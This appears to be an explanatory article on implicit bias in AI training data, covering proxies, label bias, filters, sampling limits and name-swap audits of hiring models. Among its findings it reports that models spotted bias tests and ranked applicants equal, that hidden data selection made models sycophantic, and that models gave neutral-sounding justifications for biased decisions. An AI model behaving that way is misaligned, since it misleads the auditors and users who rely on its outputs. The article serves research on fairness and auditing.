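# Implicit Bias in Training Data, and How to Build Trust in Data That Companies Cannot Publish

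## What is implicit bias in training data, and why is trust in the data a problem?

Implicit bias in training data is a pattern in an AI model's training examples that leads the model to treat groups of people differently, even though no one stated or intended the difference. A bank's old loan files, a hospital's patient records and a large collection of web pages can all contain such patterns. Models trained on such data help decide who gets an interview, a loan or extra medical care.

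People outside the company that built a model can rarely check its training data for bias, because companies keep the data secret for commercial, legal and privacy reasons. A company may have searched its data and found nothing wrong, but outsiders have little reason to believe it. Publishing the data would let anyone check, but it would also cause other harm.

### How a model learns from data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the simplest case, each training example has features (what the model receives, such as the words of a résumé) and a label (the answer it should give, such as "hired"). The training program feeds in the features, compares the model's output with the label, computes a penalty for the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the penalty. It repeats this until the average penalty over the dataset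 is low. The model tends to learn any pattern that lowers the average penalty, whether or not the engineers want it to.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how developers usually set aside part of the data, using some of it to choose between versions of the model and the rest for a final test. The test data normally comes from the same source as the training data, so a high score shows that the model reproduces the source well, including its flaws.

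Developers train large language models in two stages. First, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, where the right answer is whatever fragment actually comes next. Then workers write good answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and developers use these human labels to train the model to produce answers like the ones the workers wrote or preferred. Training data includes the material used in both stages, including the workers' answers and marks.

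### What the term covers

Open prejudice sits in single items, such as a slur on a web page or a manager's note that a job is unsuitable for women. A reader can point to the item and a filter can delete it. Implicit bias lies in the counts and correlations across many items, each of which may look harmless. One rejected application from a woman reveals nothing. Several thousand, set beside the men's, might. (Psychologists use the same phrase for attitudes that people hold without being aware of them. Such attitudes are one source of slanted data, but data can acquire a slant with no prejudiced person anywhere near it.)

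Statisticians use "bias" in another sense, to mean a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, or between a sample and the population it represents. Suresh and Guttag show that a sample can be unbiased in this sense and still produce an unfair model. A group that makes up 5% of a population will make up about 5% of an unbiased sample, and a model trained on that sample may do worse on the group because the sample includes so few of its members. A developer who deliberately collects extra examples from the group makes the sample statistically biased but may well make the model fairer.

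Legally, the most important groups are those defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the law forbids discrimination. Deleting the attribute from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because a proxy such as a postcode can carry the same information.

### How bias gets into the data

The simplest way bias enters training data is when the data underrepresents some groups of people, which researchers call representation bias. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a model trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs from Pakistan or India than in those from North America or Western Europe.

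Historical bias can occur even when the records are complete and accurate, because the model reproduces the decisions or conditions they record. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that followed the school's past admissions. Between 1982 and 1986, the school turned away as many as 60 women and people from ethnic minorities a year on that basis.

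Measurement bias comes from recording a poor proxy for the thing of interest. Someone who wants to predict crime usually has data on arrests, and the same amount of crime leads to more arrests in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the errors were random, a model given enough data would settle on the same parameters as it would with perfect measurements. But when the errors differ between groups, more data of the same kind only reinforces the bias.

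Label bias is a slant in the judgements of the people who label the data. Suresh and Guttag treat it as a form of measurement bias, but it deserves its own name now that human ratings guide the later training of language models. They illustrate it with two hypothetical engineers. The first builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The second builds a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it rates women too low. He also collects more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings have the same slant. A company that says it has "balanced" its data may therefore have fixed a shortage of examples without fixing biased labels.

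### A worked example

A company that wants software to screen résumés might train a model on 10,000 past applications, each labeled with whether the company's managers hired the applicant.

| | Applied | Hired | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,000 | 1,800 | 30% |
| Women | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most favoured group. Here it is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67. A model that learns to copy the managers' decisions will produce roughly the same ratio among new applicants with similar résumés.

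The number alone does not show the cause. The managers may have favoured men or relied on biased interview scores. "Hired" may be a poor measure of who would have done the job well. Or the women who applied may, on average, have had less of the experience that the job needed, in which case some people would not call the gap bias.

US enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb to judge this ratio. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 1978). The employer may defend the procedure with evidence that it is a valid measure for the job. The ratio in the résumé data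 is below 0.8, and to reach that threshold the managers would have had to hire 960 women instead of 800.

Under the rule, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If ten men and ten women had applied and the company had hired three of the men and two of the women, the ratio would again be 0.67, but one different decision would have closed the gap. With 10,000 applications, chance is not a plausible explanation, because the gap of ten percentage points is about eleven times what chance alone would typically produce.

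The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on unequal results alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, and the commission plans to rescind them. They stay in effect until it does, according to a briefing by the law firm Seyfarth, *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026), and the statute itself still allows claims over unequal results. The ratio remains useful whatever happens to the rule, and New York City's audit law for hiring software also relies on it. A ratio below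 0.8 is a reason to investigate but has never been proof of discrimination.

### Two measures of fairness that conflict

A model satisfies demographic parity when it selects applicants from every group at the same rate, which makes the impact ratio 1. Other measures compare the model's mistakes across groups. The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the model selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it selects. A model has equal error rates if both rates are the same for every group.

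A model often cannot meet both standards, even though each sounds fair. Suppose the managers were always right, so that the 1,800 men and 800 women they hired were exactly the suitable ones. Three models now screen the same 10,000 people.

| Model | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Suitable men rejected | Unsuitable women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the managers | 1,800 | 800 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
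| Adds women until rates match | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1.00 | 0 | 400 of 3,200 (12.5%) |
| Removes men until rates match | 1,200 | 800 | 1.00 | 600 of 1,800 (33%) | 0 |

The model that copies the managers makes no mistakes but fails demographic parity. The other two achieve parity, one by accepting unsuitable women but no unsuitable men, and the other by rejecting suitable men but no suitable women.

Better engineering would not help. If a share *p* of a group is suitable, and the model has true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f*, it selects a share *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of that group. Suitable shares of 0.30 for men and 0.20 for women, with the same *t* and *f* for both, give selection rates that differ by (*t* − *f*) × (0.30 − 0.20). The difference is zero only if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model selects suitable and unsuitable people equally often and is useless. A decent model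 with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 for both sexes would select 31% of the men and 24% of the women, so its impact ratio would be 0.77, below four-fifths, despite equal error rates.

All of this assumed that the managers were right. Suppose instead that women were suitable as often as men, so that 1,200 of them could have done the job and the managers overlooked 400. The model that copies the managers then rejects a third of the suitable women and none of the suitable men, and it fails both standards. Yet a company that checks the model against its own hiring records will find no errors for either sex. Error rates are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them, and the company cannot tell from the hiring column whether the managers were right.

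People who agree on every number can still disagree about which differences count as bias. Some hold that unequal results need a justification, while others object only to unequal treatment. The setting also matters. Suresh and Guttag point out that predictions unrelated to sex or ethnicity may make sense in hiring but would be wrong in medicine, where both can help a doctor interpret symptoms. Their image search example has no agreed answer. In 2018 women led 5% of the 500 largest US companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, but it might also have reinforced a stereotype. Google changed its results to show more women.

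### Why the company's word is not enough

Suppose the company with the résumé model declares it free of bias. The company has the 10,000 records. A woman whom the model turns down has only her own rejection, so she cannot compute a ratio or learn that one exists. An employer who bought the software from a vendor can check little more than she can. A good report also helps the company sell its software and avoid lawsuits, whether or not the report is true. Firms would make the same claim whether their data were sound or slanted, so readers learn little from it.

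The company can mislead without lying, because it chooses the measure, the groups and the test data. From the same records, it could truthfully report that its model matches the managers' decisions equally well for both sexes, while a critic could truthfully report an impact ratio of 0.67. In two standard test sets for face analysis, only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images showed darker-skinned women, so a commercial system could fail on them with little effect on its overall score. The failure became clear in 2018, when the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru broke the results down by sex and skin type and found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women and under 1% for lighter-skinned men.

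Sometimes the company does not know either, because it cannot compute an impact ratio unless someone has recorded each applicant's sex or ethnicity. Under the US guidelines, employers should keep such records, and in some circumstances the EEOC and the other agencies may infer adverse impact when the records are missing. Seyfarth notes that the EEOC plans to rescind this record-keeping duty as well.

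Three kinds of auditor could check the company's claim. Its own staff can carry out an internal audit. An outside body that is not a public authority can carry out a third-party audit. A public authority can use regulator access, which is its legal power to demand documents, data or use of a model.

What any of them can establish depends on what they are allowed to examine. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With it, an auditor could submit two résumés that differ only in the applicant's first name and compare the scores. Access to the model's internals, meaning its parameters and intermediate calculations, helps an auditor trace which features moved a score. Documents such as labelling instructions and records of where the data came from would reveal that "suitable" meant "hired by a manager", which outputs could at best hint at. With the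 data itself, the auditor can count 800 hires among 4,000 women and check whether the documents describe the records correctly. But without access to the model as well, the auditor could not tell whether it had learned the pattern.

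## Why is bias hard to find by looking at the data?

An auditor with full access to a dataset can still miss its bias. The résumé data are easy to check because each applicant has a row with columns for sex and outcome. Most training data have no such columns, and an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion even from a table that has them.

### There is too much to read

The largest text collections contain billions of documents, so an auditor can read only a sample. Suppose a share *p* of the documents is faulty. One random document is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random documents are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the sample turns out clean, the auditor can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this outcome very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

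(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If *n* random items contain no faults, the fault rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

An auditor who reads 3,000 random documents and finds nothing wrong can therefore say that fewer than about one in 1,000 is faulty. In a collection of a billion documents, up to a million could still be faulty. To bring that limit down to 1,000, the auditor would need to read three million documents and find no faults. At a minute per document, this would take one full-time reader about 25 years. The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every fault. If readers miss half of them, the limits double.

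Sampling, which China requires of companies that develop generative AI, works well for common faults. A problem in one document out of 100 is almost certain to turn up in a random sample of 3,000. But small groups may barely appear in the sample. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) classified 0.07% of the documents in C4, a widely used collection of 365 million English web documents, as African American English. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about two of them, far too few to judge how the collection represents the people who write that way.

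### Each record can look harmless

The rule of three applies to faults that a reader can spot in a single document, but implicit bias often appears only when someone compares groups, as with the men and women in the résumé data.

In web text, the auditor must first decide what to compare. Dodge and colleagues chose by looking at a model's behaviour. They put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model whose early training had used C4. Each question named people from two of 15 ethnicities and asked, for example, which one was a bad driver. The model tended to favour the answer "Jewish" for flattering questions and "Arab" for unflattering ones. They then counted the emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The counts covered 4.6 million words, and nobody would notice such a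 difference by reading paragraphs. They add that they did not show that this difference caused the model's preference.

Without a lead like this, an auditor could compare every group on every trait, but with 50 groups and 1,000 traits, that takes 50,000 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 2,500 of them would look significant even if the data contained no real differences between groups.

The data also often do not record who belongs to which group. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) had to train a model to label the gender of the people in that collection of captioned web images before it could measure gender bias. Any errors in those labels carry over into the bias measurements.

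Counting how often a group appears is easier, but it can miss what a model learns to associate with that group. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social bias in image generators, found that omissions in all the models it tested tended towards discrimination, with groups left out more in some kinds of scene than in others. This suggests that the models had learned stereotyped associations, because scarcity alone would lead them to leave out a rarely pictured group to a similar degree in every kind of scene.

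### Deleting a column leaves proxies behind

Suppose the company deletes the sex column from the résumé data before training. Suppose also that 1,600 of the 4,000 women and 300 of the 6,000 men have taken a career break. The managers ignored career breaks, hiring 30% of the men and 20% of the women whether or not the applicant had taken one.

| | Men | Women | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
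| Career break | 300 | 1,600 | 410 of 1,900 | 21.6% |
| No career break | 5,700 | 2,400 | 2,190 of 8,100 | 27.0% |

The managers never marked applicants down for career breaks, but a model given only career breaks will learn to do so, only because most people with a break are women. If the model selects applicants at the rates in the table, it will choose 26.8% of the men and 24.9% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.93. That is better than the original 0.67, so deleting the column helped. But a résumé contains many other clues, such as colleges, sports and wording. If together they reveal every applicant's sex, the ratio can fall back to 0.67.

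Amazon ran into this problem with an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that its engineers had worked on such programs since 2014. The tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon noticed in 2015 and edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral. By early 2017 it had given up on the tool because it could not be sure the tool would not learn other ways to discriminate, as Privacy International recounts in *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Amazon could not rule this out even though it had full access to its own data and model.

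In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) tested how much a company would have to delete from résumés to hide applicants' gender. They used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms, matched men with women who had similar experience, degrees and skills, and trained programs to tell the two apart. They scored each program by the probability that it rates a random man's résumé as more likely to be male than a random woman's. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

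A simple program that counted words scored 0.85 at predicting sex from the full text. After the researchers removed names, hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress", it scored 0.75, but a more advanced language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped text. The researchers had to delete the 40,000 features that best predicted sex to lower that model's score to 0.54, and a separate model for screening applicants began losing accuracy long before that point. The 0.54 may understate how well sex could still be predicted, because they did not retrain the language model on the reduced text, where it might have found new clues.

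Newer work has found the same problem in AI-written text. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, giving each profile 40 different names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier still identified the gender of the removed name for 82.5% of the résumés from GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The most predictive word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often under women's names. There was almost no detectable difference between résumés written under Turkish and German names.

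Leininger and colleagues point out that being able to infer a trait from data does not prove discrimination, because a hiring system might not use that trait. In another experiment, however, language models used for hiring did. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore by changing details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models inferred ethnicity and gender from these details and favoured the résumés that pointed to Chinese or white men.

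### The label can measure the wrong thing

Measurement bias can remain even when every record is accurate and the model predicts its label well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial program that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

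At one large academic hospital, the researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a system that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

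Race was not among the program's inputs. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the program underestimated how sick they were relative to white patients. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the difference in cost, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and unequal treatment by doctors.

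An auditor would have found that the amounts in the claims data were correct and that the program's cost predictions were fair across races. The researchers found the bias only because they compared the scores with a separate measure of health. To explain it, they needed the inputs, the scores, the label and the later medical records.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. As a first fix, the researchers suggested replacing future cost with a label that combined cost and health, while keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

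### Filters leave no trace in the finished data

Developers usually discard much of what they collect from the web, and the finished dataset does not show what they removed. Dodge and colleagues could study the filters behind C4 only because they also had versions of the data from before filtering.

C4 started as 1.1 billion English documents from a single snapshot of the web from April 2019. One filter deleted every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's autocomplete suggestions clean. This filter alone removed about 30 million documents, including a much larger share of those associated with some groups than with others.

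| Variety of English | Share of documents the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The researchers estimated these varieties with a program trained on 60 million tweets, so the table describes dialects, not the writers' ethnicity. They also sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientations were the most likely to be deleted, and some of them were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

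Someone who had only the finished version of C4 would see very little African American English, but could not tell whether the web contained little of it or the word-list filter had removed it. The filter did remove some, but the rates imply that even without the filter, the dialect would have made up only about 0.1% of the documents.

More recent filters often use trained models instead of word lists, but they have similar problems. The quality filter for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was more likely to approve text from larger schools and schools in wealthier and urban areas, according to a summary of earlier research in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that modern open collections still often underrepresent and misrepresent African American language. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited current filters and found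 that they disproportionately flagged text that mentioned transgender people, women and Central Americans. Human reviewers would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

### Machines notice patterns that people miss

People may not see a pattern that a model can use, even when they look carefully. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, took a million images from each of three large, varied collections and trained a neural network to tell which collection an image came from. On new images, it was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the same task. They had unlimited time and could browse the labelled training images, but they averaged 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%.

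The network still scored about 80% after Liu and He blurred the images or distorted their colours, which suggests that it was not just detecting traces of image compression or something equally superficial. When they split a single collection at random into three parts, the network did no better than chance at matching new images to the right part. So the three original collections differed in consistent ways, although Liu and He could not say what most of the differences were.

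Liu and He warn that by "dataset bias" they mean differences in how the collections cover the world, not social bias. But such differences could easily become proxies for traits such as race. Suppose one hospital supplied most of the scans of Black patients in a medical dataset. Anything distinctive about that hospital's images would then carry information about race, even if no doctor could see it. This possibility is realistic, because researchers have since run the same kind of test on 15 public collections of brain scans, as *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) notes.

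### Traits can pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
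3. They train a "student" model on the remaining number lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often says cats.

Nobody could find the preference by reading the numbers. Researchers disagree about how it passes from the teacher to the student. One theory is that a model cannot become more likely to produce the word "cat" without also becoming more likely to produce certain unrelated numbers, so the teacher's lists contain those numbers slightly too often. A student that learns to produce them would also pick up the preference. This would help explain why the teacher and the student had to start from the same base model in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, though later studies have found weak transfer between different base models.

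The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Students of a teacher model that favored wolves, trained with the model's default instructions, named wolves in up to 50% of their answers when the researchers kept those instructions, but in only about 13% when they left them out, compared with 9% for a model without this training.

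*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) refuted the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, for add-ons of every size. When Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each size, the smallest add-ons passed on the preference most strongly. Full retraining also passed it on if the student saw enough data. It had little effect with 25,800 number lists but a strong effect with 500,000.

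The trait can also pass to a model through data that people would actually use. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers started with an existing dataset of 740,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. They kept 25,000 pairs for which a small model agreed more with the markings when given a particular hidden instruction. Several models trained on those pairs became more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please the user, or showed other undesirable behaviour, depending on the instruction. The researchers wrote no new text and changed no markings, so the trait came entirely from their choice of pairs. The paper also introduces a method that can detect such traits by examining what a student model has learned, rather than by reading the data.

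Most of these experiments involve simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, country or religion. They show that training data can pass on a preference in a hidden way, but not how often ordinary training data carry a bias against a group in this way. The question matters more as language models write, filter and label a growing share of other models' training data.

### The same data can produce different models

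Even a complete description of the data would not be enough to predict how a model trained on it behaves, because the training method also matters. Feng and colleagues trained student models on the same 25,800 number lists. A fully retrained student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible add-on did so 87% of the time. They conclude that audits of AI-written data should take into account how a developer will use it.

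Bias also depends on the mix of sources. In C4 as a whole, the gap in positive words between "Jewish" and "Arab" was 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in C4's *New York Times* articles, and there was none in its Al Jazeera articles. A developer who shows the model some sources more often than others therefore changes the pattern it learns, even without adding or deleting a document.

Developers also adjust models after their main training, which can reduce some biases. In the *BiasIG* tests, newer image generators were fairer than older ones to begin with, but methods designed to remove bias had limited effect.

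The way a company uses a model can make a pattern stronger. The résumé model whose only input was career breaks had an impact ratio of 0.93 when it selected people at the rates it had learned. Suppose the company instead shortlists the 2,600 applicants with the highest scores. Applicants without a career break all score higher than those with one, so the whole shortlist comes from the 8,100 people without a break. If the company picks among them at random, it shortlists about 30% of the men and 19% of the women. The impact ratio is then 0.63, which is lower than the managers' own 0.67, even though the data and the model haven't changed.

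### What inspection can still find

Inspection can still be useful. Obermeyer and colleagues found a serious bias and its cause because they had good access and a second measure to compare with the label. Auditors who know what they are looking for can also search the whole collection instead of a sample. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents a tool that counts how many documents contain a given word, phrase, or combination of them, and it covers collections of up to 3.9 billion documents. Even its basic statistics show that the Pile, a popular open collection, includes at least one document with no text and another with 28 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

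Simple counts can also expose representation bias. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51% of the pages in C4 came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines had 0.1% or less, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where the author lives. Google's patent search, which includes machine translations of foreign patents, supplied more text than any other website. C4 also contained the answers to some common tests of language models. It included almost 25% of the reference summaries for one summarising test, so a model trained on C4 could score well by memorising them.

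These methods work best for words, sources and groups that the auditor has thought to look up, and much less well for proxies, poorly chosen labels and traits hidden in lists of numbers. They also need the actual training data. The table of collections in *What's In My Big Data?* shows that for several well-known models, including GPT-2 and the first LLaMA, the tool searched a substitute for the exact version used in training, in some cases because the original data are private.

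## What can be learned about the data by testing the model?

Outsiders who cannot see a company's training data can often use the model trained on it. They send the model carefully chosen inputs and compare its outputs to infer what it learned. This needs only black-box access, so researchers and journalists often do it without asking the company. The outputs can show how a model treats people, but tracing that behaviour back to the data is harder because later adjustments to the model and the wording of the question also affect every answer.

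### Changing only the name

Economists developed the best-known test of this kind before large language models existed. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of matched-pair test on 14 language models:

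1. They collected about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs.
2. For each advertisement they created four pairs of applicants. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one.
3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
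4. They counted the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 of them and only the Black applicant in 443, which gave white names an advantage of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the white applicant would be the one accepted in about 698 of the 1,396 pairs, give or take 19. The actual count is 255 higher, more than 13 times that margin. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

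Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps were small enough to have arisen by chance because so many models were tested. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while most of the newer models favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) likewise found that five models, taken together, scored Japanese résumés higher when they had women's names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later adjustments overcorrected a bias in the original training text and then moved towards neutrality, but they did not test this explanation.

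### The question can matter as much as the name

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no reliable gap in either direction. They were checking a result from *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test about charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

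The researchers asked the models for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, for an impact ratio above 0.99.

A test that finds nothing may be too weak, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases of known size in some of the rankings. Their method measured a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect one of 0.10, so they could have missed small biases. They also used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

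The models usually identified the purpose of an obvious test. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, they described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden preference. But a test that always produces ties cannot measure bias. Mixing applicants of different quality disguised the test, and the models then identified it only 2% of the time. In these rankings, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as any ethnic group's names did.

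A badly designed test can also show a bias that isn't there. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare résumés that hinted at different ethnic backgrounds. When they forced the models to pick a winner, the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination, but the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models chose a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

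The opposite error is to pass a model that would discriminate in real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with a simple résumé test in which models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias when told not to discriminate. They then added realistic details, such as the employer's name, text from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black applicants and women. The models' written justifications for these decisions sounded neutral. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their reassuring results might not hold in a real company's hiring system.

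A model can favour a group on one question and disadvantage it on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as better qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times more likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less.

### A name test misses proxies

All these tests keep the rest of the application the same, so they miss discrimination that works through it. The résumé model whose only input was career breaks would pass a name test, because two applicants with the same work history would get the same score. Yet when the company used that model to pick a shortlist, the impact ratio was 0.63.

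To find this problem, an auditor needs a pool of applicants in which men and women each have career breaks at realistic rates. The employer has such a pool, but outsiders usually don't. Outsiders can instead vary suspected proxies one at a time, as Tan and colleagues did with languages and hobbies, but they have to think of the right ones.

### Indirect tests of association

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to look for stereotypes that people do not express openly. It compares how quickly people sort words when, for example, "science" shares a key with "men" and when it shares one with "women". In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the test for language models. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two group labels after each.

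The score is the share of words in one category that got the stereotypical label, plus the same share for the other category, minus 1. A score of 1 means that every choice fitted the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences, so its score was

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

In one response, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Yet it had done well on tests that ask about groups openly. For 98% of the ambiguous questions on one of those tests, it correctly answered that it had too little information. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

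Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed models the same statements in African American English and standard American English, then asked about the speaker without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder cases, sentenced them to death more often. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes. Training on human feedback had improved what these models said about African Americans but not how they judged the dialect.

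Later models may still have this bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that models including DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent and less polite than versions in standard English, especially when given both versions together. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on a Dutch urban dialect and found that the larger and newer ones, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, linked it most strongly with the names of people from migrant families. That result is harder to interpret, because the link could simply reflect who tends to speak the dialect.

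Results also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test for 15 stereotypes.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
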